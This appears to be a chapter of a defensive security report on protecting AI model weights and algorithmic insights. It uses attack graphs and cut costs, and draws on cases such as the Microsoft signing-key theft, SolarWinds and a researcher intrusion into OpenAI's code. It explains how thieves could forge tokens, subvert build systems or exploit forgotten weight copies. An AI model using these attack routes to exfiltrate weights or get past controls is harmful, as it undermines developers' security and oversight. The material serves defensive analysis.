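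### Algorithmic insights

The techniques used to build a model are also valuable, and they take up far less data than the weights. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for new methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival who steals two years' worth of insights needs only an eighth as much computing power to reach the same performance.

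A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights also exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. They can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors against insights, including 38 from RAND's list for weights. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

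In an attack graph for an insight, every person who understands it is a possible exit, so there is no easy cut next to the target. To protect insights, RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that fewer people and machines hold any one insight, and fewer people know the whole. This restricts daily work more than a bandwidth cap does, because it limits what colleagues may tell each other. A company might reasonably aim for SL4 on its weights and a much lower level on its insights. The cap also protects some insights indirectly, since a thief who obtains the weights can work out part of how the developer made them.

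## Signing keys and privileged identity systems as shared steps

A few cryptographic keys control access to almost everything else a company owns, and they are small enough to be stolen under any cap on outgoing data. A signing key is a secret number used to mark code or login tokens as genuine so that other systems accept them. A privileged identity system controls who holds administrator rights and issues the credentials that prove it. Many attack paths run through both, just as they run through the exits from the weight store. But capturing a signing key or an identity system also gives a thief new ways to get in, whereas defeating an egress limit only lets the thief take data out faster.

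### What a captured system adds to the graph

In the imaginary AI company, hardware login keys closed all eight attack paths at a cost of 11, compared with 13 for blocking the two exits. They work because the identity system can refuse every login made without a key.

An insider, however, can still reach the identity system without a stolen password. Once in control of it, the insider can switch off the hardware key requirement, which reopens all eight paths. The insider can also become an administrator of the weight store and the build pipeline, which adds a link to the graph from the identity system to each. These two links create eight more paths, for a total of 16, twice as many as before the company bought any protection.

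To prevent this, the company also has to block the insider's link to the identity system, which adds 4 and brings the total to 15. Blocking the exits then has the lowest total again, at 13, provided the blocks are built into hardware so that nobody can undo them from the identity system.

An analyst can allow for capture by including the extra links when first drawing the graph. The graph needs a link from each identity system to every system that accepts its credentials, and from each signing key to every machine that runs code signed with it. If capturing a system would let a thief undo a block elsewhere, the graph also needs a link that bypasses the block.

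### How a signature admits code

Software that runs a model has to read the weights, so a thief who can run a program on the right machine may not need to break in any further. Code signing restricts which programs run there. It uses a secret key to make signatures and a matching public key that can only check them.

1. Engineers write a program, and colleagues review it.
2. A build system turns the source code into a file that a machine can run.
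3. A signing service computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It combines the hash with the signing key to produce a signature.
4. The machine that holds the weights computes the hash again and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. If the signature matches, the machine runs the program. Otherwise it refuses.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed this exact file. It does not prove that the file is safe.

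The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows only tested and signed software into a weight enclave, so it also bars staff from writing and running code interactively there. The AI chips check signatures too, so a thief who fully controls a chip's host computer still cannot load an unapproved program onto the chip. Each chip accepts new firmware, the built-in software that operates the chip, only if the manufacturer has signed it. The manufacturer's signing key is therefore another shared step, and the AI developer does not control it.

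Approved programs can still leak weights when run in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a thief could copy data out by running permitted operations in an unintended order, and that current chips have no defence against this. They suggest having firmware enforce an approved order, or merging operations into larger units that engineers have checked for leaks.

### How an identity system grants administrator rights

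An identity system also relies on a signing key:

1. An engineer logs in, for example with a password and a hardware key.
2. The identity system looks up the account's rights.
3. It issues a token, a short digital document that lists the account, its rights and an expiry time, and signs it.
4. The engineer's computer sends the token to the weight server.
5. The server checks the signature and the expiry time, then grants the rights.

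In many designs, the server doesn't check with the identity system that it issued the token. This lets thousands of servers rely on one system without overloading it. But a thief who has the signing key can skip the first three steps and forge a token for any account, whatever password or hardware key its owner uses.

### Confidential inference

Code signing does not stop a thief who copies the weights to a machine that ignores signatures. Confidential inference addresses this by keeping the stored weights encrypted and releasing the decryption key only to verified software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written jointly with a company that specialises in AI security, describes how this works:

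1. The developer encrypts the weights, and a separate key service holds the decryption key.
2. The server starts a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory even the server's own operating system cannot read.
3. The hardware computes hashes of the software in the sealed area and signs a report of them, called an attestation.
4. The key service checks that the attestation is genuine and matches the approved software. It then sends the decryption key in a form that only this sealed area can open.
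5. The software decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and uses them to answer customers.

If the design works, a thief who controls the server, its network and its storage gets only an encrypted file.

The key service is now the shared step, so it matters where it runs. The most convenient place is the developer's ordinary cloud account, but a thief who gains administrator access to that account can edit one policy to give themselves permission to decrypt the weights, then do so without entering the sealed area. Running the key service on the developer's own machine prevents this attack, but such a service is hard to build securely and needs a protected connection to the cloud. A third option is to run the key service inside the sealed area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a developer effectively has to do this to meet RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5.

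The experts RAND consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed that confidential inference was the next strategic step in protecting weights, although it was not yet ready for production. By June 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered some version of it. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. For example, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and vendors do not claim that their products resist physical attacks. Confidential inference also protects the weights only while the model is answering customers, so an attacker could still steal them from an unencrypted backup left over from training.

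### Three ways the check can fail

Signed code, login tokens and attestations all rely on one system to sign and another to check. Such an arrangement can fail in three ways:

| Failure | Signed code | Login tokens | Confidential inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the key | The thief signs a malicious program | The thief writes tokens for any account | The thief forges attestations |
| The signing process approves something bad | Malicious code enters the program before signing | The identity system gives rights to an impostor | Malicious code enters the approved software |
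| The verifier accepts what it should reject | The machine runs an old version with a known flaw | The server accepts a token signed with the wrong key | The key service still trusts retired, flawed software |

Most controls address only one of these failures. A signing service can still sign a malicious file when the key is locked away, and code review does not stop a thief who can sign files.

### The Microsoft key theft

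In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, traced the whole intrusion to one signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 (*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, 2024).

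With the stolen key, the hackers could write their own login tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, so the tokens should not have opened any government mailbox. But Microsoft had started listing its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating its token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart. Its business email service accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, so the hackers could open essentially any mailbox on the service.

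The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but the company replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped replacing them that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active.

Nobody has established how the hackers got the key, though Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. Microsoft had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

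Nobody can show that better storage would have prevented the theft, because nobody knows how it happened. Other controls would have helped however the hackers got the key. Checking tokens correctly would have protected the 22 organisations, though not the consumer accounts. Replacing keys regularly would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023. The most complete fix would have been to record every token when it is issued and reject any others, which stops forgeries even while the stolen key is still valid. According to the Board, Google already did this wherever it could, although the method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

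The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. Its staff had written an alert that used logs Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes how the company has since moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware, automated their replacement, and moved the consumer signing service to machines with the same kind of sealed memory that confidential inference uses. By November 2025, about 95% of the machines that sign business tokens had moved too, according to *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login methods now cover 99.97% of pairs of users and devices. A company with 100,000 such pairs would still have 30 uncovered, and any one of them may be enough for a thief.

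### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a network-monitoring program that US government agencies used widely. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, dates the first break-in at SolarWinds to January 2019 and attributes it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers took over the automated system that builds Orion and began testing in October 2019 whether they could insert code. Between March and June 2020, they sent customers malicious updates.

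SolarWinds' own release process signed the hackers' code, so they did not need to steal the signing key. The security firm FireEye found that the malicious updates carried SolarWinds' digital signature, according to Krebs on Security (2020). SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that the hackers' software inserted the malicious code only while the build system was assembling Orion and never changed the stored source code. Reviewers could therefore have read all of the source code without finding it.

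Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received a malicious update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The hackers went further into only a few of these customers' networks. By early January 2021, US investigators had identified fewer than ten federal agencies among this smaller group, according to CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021). SolarWinds later estimated that the hackers had broken into fewer than 100 customers, as reported in The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. Compromising one build system had therefore given the hackers a possible way into about 18,000 networks, of which they used fewer than one in 180 by SolarWinds's estimate.

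A second, independent build could have cut this path, whereas keeping the signing key in special hardware would not have. If a build process is fully reproducible, two systems that start from the same source code produce identical files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend comparing the two outputs as one way to check software that will handle weights. Because SolarWinds' source code was clean, an uncompromised second system would have produced a different file from the malicious one, and the company could have refused to sign.

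Some customers had an effective control of their own because they had installed the update on networks with no outside connection, where the malicious code could not contact its operators.

### Whether to concentrate control

Security specialists disagree about how much should depend on a single system. Some favor concentration because a company can guard one system better than many. With a single identity system, the security team has one set of rules to audit, one set of logs to watch and one place to remove a departing employee's access. RAND's measures for SL1 include a single login system for the whole company. At SL2, RAND recommends moving all copies of the weights to a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this.

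Opponents point to the damage an attacker could do by compromising that one system. Microsoft used one key to sign tokens for all its consumer customers, and the checking flaw made the key work for business customers as well. The Board recommends tying keys to individual customers, so that a stolen key exposes only one customer.

However, the Board also found that Microsoft had used too many different software libraries to check tokens, which made consistent checking harder and repairs slower. It therefore recommends sharing the checking software while keeping keys separate. A stolen key exposes everything it can sign for, so separate keys limit the damage from one theft. A single library is easier to get right than several, although a flaw in it would affect every service at once.

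The Board's advice on keys doesn't transfer directly to model weights. Losing one customer's emails is better than losing every customer's, but a thief who has one copy of the weights doesn't need another. Splitting control therefore protects weights only when a thief must capture more than one part. Suppose each identity system has a 2% chance of being captured in a year, independently of the others. If ten systems each guard a full copy of the weights, the chance that a thief captures at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for one system guarding one copy. If a thief must capture two systems to reach a single copy, the chance is 0.02², or 0.04%.

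### Making capture harder or less useful

Hardware security modules are devices that sign files or tokens on request but never release the key. A thief who takes over a server that is allowed to request signatures can still misuse the key, but only until someone cuts off that access. The Board accepts that these modules may be impractical for some very large services, and recommends isolating those services' keys by other means.

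Approval by two people forces a thief to deceive or corrupt both. RAND first asks for this control at SL3. The SL5 draft requires it for sensitive commands involving the protected models or their keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The second approval adds little if both people look at the same misleading evidence, as two reviewers of SolarWinds' clean source code would have done.

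Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen token or key. The Board suggests replacing signing keys about once a month, but the key stolen from Microsoft was about seven years old. Replacement has to be automatic and reliable, or a company may stop doing it after an outage, as Microsoft did. Replacing keys does little against a thief who still controls the identity system and can issue new credentials.

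When a key is split, no single person or machine holds all of it. A company might divide a key into five shares, any three of which are enough to sign. If a thief has a 10% chance of obtaining each share, independently of the others, the chance of obtaining at least three is about 0.9%. The company can lose two shares and keep working, but if it loses three, it loses the key. RAND's SL5 benchmark rules out any backup method for recovering keys, because a thief could use it too. If the only remaining copies of a model are encrypted, a company that loses the key also loses the model.

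A company can also keep the key service offline until it needs to load the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for especially risky models. This gives a thief fewer chances to request a key, but it works better for a model that rarely restarts than for one that constantly starts on new servers.

The most direct way to contain a captured identity system is to give the weights a separate one. Suppose the imaginary company uses a second system to control logins to the weight store and the build pipeline. An insider who captures the main system can no longer reopen the links into the store, so the hardware keys, which cost 11, are enough again. The next cheapest protection is blocking the exits for 13, so the second system is worth buying only if it costs less than 2. A company that cannot close its network exit would otherwise have to pay 15, so the second system is worth up to 4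 to it.

The two systems also have to stay separate in daily work. If staff manage both from the same laptop, or if the main system can reset passwords on the second, a thief who captures one can reach the other. The SL5 draft makes such mistakes less likely because its protected network has no outside connections, so it cannot use the company's ordinary login system.

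## Attack paths missing from the graph

A company that manages two identity systems from one laptop creates an unplanned link between them, and an analyst who draws the attack graph from design documents will leave that link out. An unmodeled path is a real attack path that uses at least one such missing link. The argument that a company should build the minimum cut first assumes that no unmodeled paths exist. The company can't check this assumption by studying its graph, because the graph contains only the links somebody thought to draw. But a missing link does harm only if it is part of a path that bypasses the cut.

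### Which missing links defeat a cut

Once the cut is in place, an analyst can sort the positions in the graph into two sides. The attacker's side contains every position the attacker can still reach, and the target's side contains every position that still has an open route to the target. No position is on both sides, because an attacker who reached it could continue to the target.

A missing link defeats the cut if it runs from the attacker's side (the points the attacker can still reach) to the target's side (the points that still have an open route to the target). The attacker can reach the start of the link, cross it, and continue to the target. No other missing link can defeat the cut by itself. The cut blocks every other path to the target, so any new path must use the missing link, which requires an open route to its start and another from its end to the target.

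Several missing links can also combine into one path. If every position is on either the attacker's side or the target's side, at least one of those links must still cross from the attacker's side to the target's.

The table tests four cuts for the imaginary AI company against three links that its analyst might have missed. An old maintenance tool might let a laptop log in to the weight store. A flaw might open the build pipeline directly to the internet. Or the research cluster might hold a forgotten copy of the weights and have its own way to send that copy out.

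| Cut | Cost | Laptop → weight store | Outside → build pipeline | Research cluster → attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two exits from the weight store | 13 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Supplier → build pipeline, and research cluster → weight store | 14 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Supplier → build pipeline, and both links into the research cluster | 16 | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The three entrances | 47 | Holds | Fails | Holds |

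A more expensive cut can still be bypassed. Blocking the three entrances costs 47, but a single flaw in the build pipeline bypasses all of them. Blocking the exits fails only if the graph is missing another way out. Any missing link into or around the company begins and ends on the attacker's side of the cut, so it doesn't bypass the blocked exits.

### A forgotten copy of the weights

Suppose a researcher once copied the weights to the research cluster for an experiment and never deleted the copy. A thief who reaches the cluster can send that copy out without touching the weight store. If the company knew about this exit, it could block it for 4. The forgotten copy raises the number of attack paths from 8 to 11, and the old cut of 13 leaves the three new ones open.

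The minimum cut of the corrected graph has a capacity of 16. It consists of the links from the supplier to the build pipeline (5), from the identity system to the research cluster (7) and from the insider to the research cluster (4). No smaller cut exists, because the graph can carry a flow of 16, with 5 units passing through the build pipeline and 11 through the research cluster. Of those 11, 4 leave by the new exit and 7 continue through the weight store.

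A company that has already blocked the two exits should keep those blocks and add one at the new exit for 4. This brings its total to 17, only 1 more than if it had known about the copy from the beginning. The more serious problem is that the weights were exposed until the repair. Repairs can also cost more. If blocking the new exit cost 20, the cheapest repair would be to block both links into the research cluster for 11, bringing the total to 24.

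A company that had chosen the cut costing 16 at the outset would have seemed wasteful, because its graph showed a complete cut for 13. The more expensive cut would still have worked despite the forgotten copy. But the maintenance tool on the laptop would have defeated that cut and not the cheaper one, so neither is safer against every omission.

Forgotten copies of the weights are a realistic example of a missing attack path. In its entry on less protected copies, RAND mentions checkpoints left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to be temporary. An attacker can steal the weights from such a copy even if the company's security is otherwise comprehensive. In one of RAND's cases from outside AI, attackers took Uber's user data from backups in a less protected environment.

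### How the position of a cut affects the risk

The number of possible missing links that would bypass the cut depends on how the cut divides the graph. If *k* of the graph's *n* positions are on the target's side, then *k* × (*n* − *k*) possible links run from the attacker's side to the target's. If each exists independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one exists is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*(*n* − *k*)).

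In a graph with 100 positions, a probability of 0.001 per possible link means about ten unknown links. A cut that splits the positions into two groups of 50 has 2,500 possible links across it, so the chance of a bypass is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or 92%. A cut that isolates only the target has 99 possible links across it, so the chance is 1 − 0.999⁹⁹, or 9.4%.

| Positions on the target's side | Possible links across the cut | *p* = 0.0001 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.01 |
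|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.0% | 9.4% | 63% |
| 10 | 900 | 8.6% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 22% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured *p* for a real AI developer, and the calculation leaves out several things that matter.

The calculation doesn't account for attackers searching for links. A thief who finds the exits closed will look for another way out of the systems that hold the weights, and any such link would defeat the cut. Staff may also create these links more often than other links, because people who work with weights need to copy and move them. If unknown links into the target were about 25 times as likely as other unknown links, isolating the target would be no safer than cutting the graph in half. But the calculation also assumes that the attacker finds every existing link, which overstates the risk from an amateur.

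Unknown links are not independent either, because one flaw in shared software can open many at once. Suppose the 2,500 possible links fall into 25 groups of 100, and each group depends on one piece of software with a 0.001 chance of a flaw that opens the whole group. Each link is as likely to exist as before, but the chance of a bypass falls from 92% to about 2.5%. But when a bypass occurs, a hundred links open together, and several of the company's protections may fail for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and many attack-graph models rule it out by assumption. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015), for example, assumes that exploiting a flaw on one machine does not change the chance of exploiting the same flaw on another.

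The result also depends on how the analyst draws the graph. The imaginary company's graph has nine positions, so blocking the exits leaves 8 × 1 = 8 places for a harmful missing link, and blocking the entrances leaves 1 × 8 = 8. The formula therefore rates the two cuts as equally safe. But it counts "outside" as one position, when that position represents every potential attacker, and together they have far more unknown ways in than the count reflects.

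The percentages are therefore not forecasts. But the calculation gives a reason to prefer the cut closer to the weights when two cuts cost about the same, provided the company can examine the few systems near the weights more thoroughly than the rest of its network.

### How much real graphs leave out

RAND calls its list of 38 attack vectors "not exhaustive" and assumes that attackers, especially states, have others that security experts don't yet know about. Most campaigns by well-resourced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A list based on detected attacks will therefore underestimate what states can do.

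IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, by 1974, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it then. Researchers did not publish it until the late 1980s, so for more than a decade any attack graph drawn from public knowledge would have left it out. Cases like this show that unknown vectors exist but not how many there are now.

*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) measured how much an attack graph missed. The researchers set up eight fictitious organisations with 199 target machines, listed the machines' flaws with a commercial scanner, and fed the results to MulVAL, a well-known program that generates attack graphs. Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, then attacked the networks for two days.

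The attackers broke into 29% of the machines that the graph showed as impossible to compromise, but fewer than 10% of those it showed as possible to compromise. Both teams used only publicly available tools, which suggests that most of the missing links were ordinary ones. Sommestad and Sandström blame errors in the scanner, and earlier research had found that such scanners detect only about half of the flaws in a network. They also blame the way MulVAL interpreted the scanner's results, but they see little reason to doubt the program's reasoning and expect that correct inputs would produce correct graphs.

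The 29% figure does not apply to a weight store. The test machines ran older software than a typical company's machines do, and the simulated users clicked every link and attachment they received. A developer can also map the few systems around the weights by hand, more carefully than a scanner can map a whole office. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a system has no attack path just because the analysis found none.

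Programs that generate attack graphs can also include unrealistic paths. *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (2022) cites a finding that this can happen, for instance, because the programs check only whether two machines can communicate and simplify how applications depend on each other. Unrealistic paths are less dangerous than missing ones because they can only make a defender overspend.

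The model in *Exact Inference Techniques* deliberately leaves out zero-days, social engineering (tricking people) and insiders, which together account for a large part of RAND's list. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues more broadly that attack graphs amount to a blocklist of known bad behaviour, with no mechanism for unknown attacks. This is true of a graph that a scanner fills in flaw by flaw, but less so of a cut at the exits, which works however the thief got in. An analyst can also add a link for a flaw that nobody has found yet.

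*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* simulated a defender who knows less than the attacker. The defender could guard only a random part of the graph, such as 75% of the nodes, while the attacker could use all of it. Both defensive strategies it compared did worse, by about the same amount. The study uses this setup to model zero-days, but real attackers don't find flaws at random places. A defender facing a skilled attacker could therefore lose more than the simulations suggest.

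Even deliberately isolated networks can have unknown links. Many classified US networks run automatic tests for internet access, and one expert told RAND that unintended communications on such networks occurred about 300 times a year. Many of these links may last only briefly, so an analyst who inspected the network at another time would miss them. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* that a misconfiguration gave some cybersecurity tests of AI models live internet access in 2026, although the testers believed the tests were offline, and that one case from January went unnoticed until August.

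### The route to OpenAI's private code

The security test of OpenAI that became public in September 2026 had taken place in July. Three researchers from the firm Hacktron, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe a route that began at the company's public help forum:

1. From the internet to control of the forum, through a flaw in a library that processes uploaded images.
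2. From the forum to employees' ChatGPT accounts, through a mistake in the login system that the forum shared with OpenAI's other services.
3. From those accounts to OpenAI's internal code, which employees had connected to their accounts.

The test took less than 72 hours. To avoid reading anything sensitive, the researchers proved they had access by proposing a harmless change to the internal code, and then stopped.

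A few days earlier, an attack graph of OpenAI could have shown the forum, the login system and the code as separate systems but missed the route between them. The image library's maintainers had changed the faulty code the year before, but they had not recorded the change as a security fix, and the version packaged with the forum software lacked it. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, found that the change was missing when the researchers asked it to inspect the package.

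The analyst also has to decide which systems to leave out of the graph. OpenAI had explicitly excluded the forum, which another company hosts, from its bug bounty programme. It paid the researchers $6,500 for the mistake on its own side, not for their work on the forum. Companies often have good reasons not to invite attacks on a supplier's systems, and the exclusion doesn't prove that OpenAI's own analysts ignored the forum. But attackers have no reason to avoid the systems that a bug bounty programme excludes.

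The researchers did not report reaching any weights. The new links would not have weakened a cut at the exits from a weight store, because such a cut is designed for an attacker who can already reach every position the links connect. The links were more serious for the company's techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that algorithmic insights exist partly in source code, so a thief who reads the code has already reached one of the targets. A thief who could also get a malicious change past the reviewers would have a route into the build pipeline.

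OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after the first report. It also revoked the affected sessions and login tokens, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

A flaw in widely used cryptography is a more general kind of missing link. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so earlier attack graphs omitted links that were already there.

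The US government had issued its own warning three days earlier, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

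The companies and the government have not disclosed which methods are affected, how the models found the weaknesses, or how much computing power an attack would take. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The weaknesses are also unrelated to a theoretical attack on post-quantum methods that Anthropic had announced on 30 November. Independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

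*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. These methods protect most web traffic. In guidance for the most sensitive government systems, the NSA tells operators to remove several methods, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software. It does not call them broken, and it suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a possible stopgap. That advice would be odd if the agency believed RSA had failed completely, but it is compatible with a weakness that reduces the safety margin.

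An analyst protecting weights has to work out which controls would fail if one of these methods did. A machine that runs only signed code is protected only if attackers cannot derive the secret key from the public one. If an attacker could derive it, locking the secret key in special hardware would not help, and the graph would need a new link from the outside to every machine that trusts the signature. Login tokens, staff hardware keys and the attestations used in confidential inference may all depend on the same mathematics, so they could all fail from this common cause. A physical cap on outgoing data would keep working because it does not check signatures, unless the device accepts signed updates that change its limit.

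A thief who recorded encrypted weights as they moved between two data centres could decrypt them years later if the method the data centres used to agree on their key had since been broken. No cut made after the recording can prevent this, because new encryption protects only later transfers. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data so that they can read it once they have the means.

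The disclosures also make one of RAND's judgements look dated. In 2024 it described breaking foundational encryption as very costly and rare, and expected only a few capable states to manage it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed signature method, and improve attacks on a reduced version of the standard cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use. Within a few months, two companies' models had separately found weaknesses in methods that are in use. Because the two groups made these findings independently and within months of each other, a third may well find similar weaknesses. Both companies have restricted access to the findings, and nobody has reported a thief using them.

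### Faster discovery opens and closes links

AI models are also finding ordinary software flaws much faster than people did. In April 2026, Anthropic said models could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. RTÉ reports that within weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, some unnoticed for decades. Such a model can help attackers find new links in the attack graph and help defenders close them.

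A flaw serves as a link from the day an attacker finds it until the day the company installs a fix. If conditions are steady, the average number of usable flaws is the number attackers find each year times the average number of years each one stays usable. These lifetimes used to be long. RAND cites a 2017 study in which a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding the same flaw.

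Suppose attackers find 20 flaws a year in the software that an AI developer uses. Defenders take five years on average to find each flaw, and another three months to install a fix. Attackers then have 20 × 5.25 = 105 usable flaws at any time. The table shows what happens if AI makes one or both sides ten times as fast at finding flaws, while installing a fix still takes three months.

| Who finds flaws ten times as fast | Found by attackers each year | Years each one lasts | Usable at any time |
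|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 5.25 | 105 |
| Defenders only | 20 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Attackers only | 200 | 5.25 | 1,050 |
| Both | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |

When both sides speed up equally, the defender is worse off, because installing fixes does not get any faster. To get back to 105, the company would have to install fixes in about nine days instead of three months. The assumption of steady conditions may be too pessimistic, since old software contains a limited number of flaws. If vendors fix them faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually find fewer.

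Fixes spread unevenly after the break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI closed its part of the route within a day, and the makers of the forum software had a fix ready in two days. But organisations that run the forum software on their own machines had to rebuild it themselves, and a fix for the image library had existed for a year without reaching them. In an open letter in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations urged companies and governments to fix existing weaknesses in their software, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

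AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to a closed group of partners. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. In the example, giving only defenders the faster tools for a time can reduce the usable flaws from 105 towards 15. The benefit depends on companies installing the fixes before attackers get similar models.

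Weaknesses in cryptography take longer to fix than flaws in a single program because the same methods are built into so many systems. Sabin (2026) explains in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA wants organisations to be able to swap cryptographic methods quickly, but some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole working life. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. US government organisations have until 2031 to replace the signature methods on their most important systems. If a developer adds forged signatures to its attack graph today, that link will probably stay open for months, and for longer wherever it depends on a supplier's chips or devices.

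## Choosing protections when the graph is incomplete

A developer's attack graph will never be complete, so the developer has to choose protections using an incomplete one. The graph can still be used to compare designs, but the developer has to consider how well each design would protect the weights if the graph were missing a link or a control had an undiscovered flaw.

### Counting the flaws an attacker needs

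Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed measuring the risk from zero-days by counting the unknown flaws an attacker would need. Many researchers had regarded this risk as impossible to measure because nobody can rate the danger of an undiscovered flaw. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) extended the method, which treats every program that accepts network connections as if it had an unknown flaw that could give an attacker control of the machine. An asset is *k*-zero-day safe if an attacker needs at least *k* different unknown flaws to compromise it. A flaw counts once, even if the attacker uses it on several machines.

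In one example, an attacker on the internet wants to control an internal server. A firewall blocks direct connections to it, but the attacker can connect to a web server on the same network. Both servers run the same remote-login program. No program has a known flaw, so an ordinary attack graph shows no path, regardless of the other settings.

If the web server accepts logins from anywhere, an attacker can use a single flaw in the login program to take over the web server and then the internal server, so *k* is 1. If the web server accepts logins only from a short list of addresses, the attacker also needs a flaw in the web software, the address filter or the firewall, so *k* rises to 2. These two settings would look equally safe in an ordinary attack graph.

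A complete cut in an ordinary attack graph guarantees only that *k* is at least 1, which is weak protection against a state. Stuxnet, a computer worm that targeted industrial control systems, used four different zero-days.

The measure can also show where an extra copy of data is dangerous. Wang and colleagues tried three places for a backup server in a network where *k* was 2. One left *k* at 2, one lowered it to 1, and one raised it to 3. The increase assumes the attacker must compromise both the original and the backup, as someone trying to destroy the data would. Someone stealing model weights needs only one copy, so an extra copy can lower *k* or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

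Finding the exact value of *k*, the fewest flaws an attacker needs, is NP-hard, but checking whether a few would be enough is feasible. A network with 200 possible flaws has about 66 million sets of four or fewer, and a program can test them all. That covers an attacker as well equipped as the makers of Stuxnet, which used four zero-day flaws.

Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues object in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the original method needs a complete attack graph. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by including connections that a firewall currently blocks, since a flaw could reopen them. But a server that nobody recorded is still missing from the graph, so the measure handles unknown flaws in known systems much better than it handles unrecorded systems.

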